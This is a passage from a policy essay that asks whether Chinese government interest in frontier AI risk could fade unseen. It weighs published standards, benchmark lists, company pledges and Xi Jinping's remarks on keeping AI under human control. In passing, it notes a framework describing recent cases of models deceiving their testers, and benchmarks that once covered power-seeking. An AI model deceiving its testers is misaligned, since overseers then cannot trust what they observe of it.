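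Chinese policy did retreat when requirements were expensive, which supports this explanation. After the concessions of 2023, standards drafters also cut the share of safety labels required for fine-tuning. But modest commitments can explain only why there was no dramatic fall, not why the wording grew stronger. The stronger wording probably owed more to the behaviour of the models and the party's own fear of losing control. The mandatory agent standard will be a better test, because companies will have a reason to fight it.

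### Could a fall happen unseen?

If Chinese scientists lost influence with officials, there might be no public sign of it. In Britain, the scientists' advice reached the prime minister in a letter, which his office published a day later and he quoted to MPs. If a future prime minister ignored such a letter, journalists and opposition politicians would probably find out. Chinese scientists' memos are secret. Officials could stop reading Xue Lan's memos or inviting Yao to briefings without outsiders noticing, because both men could keep their titles and go on speaking at conferences.

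There are possible signs of a quiet retreat in China. DeepSeek may have dropped out of the company pledge in the second round, and CAICT's published benchmark results no longer covered power-seeking. The AI law lost priority, though the government never announced that it had dropped it. Outsiders noticed these changes only by comparing two published versions of a text or list, and many decisions in Beijing produce no published version at all.

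The objection is strong on the scientists' access but weaker on policy. A government that had secretly lost interest in frontier risk would have little reason to publish a third framework for domestic engineers, with recent cases of models deceiving their testers, or to start work on a compulsory standard. Xi also kept raising the subject. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Because he was speaking to a foreign president, the remark is weaker evidence than the domestic texts.

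The United States was hardly more transparent about the same meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Neither government would therefore have a text to cite if the other abandoned it.

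The claim of an unseen fall is also hard to test, because any silence can count as evidence for it. But a real retreat should eventually have effects that outsiders can check. It should delay or narrow the agent standard, weaken the ethics reviews through exemptions, or interrupt the releases of TC260's framework, which has appeared every September since 2024. Some of the signatories might also lose their official posts. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but several together would be hard to explain as routine.
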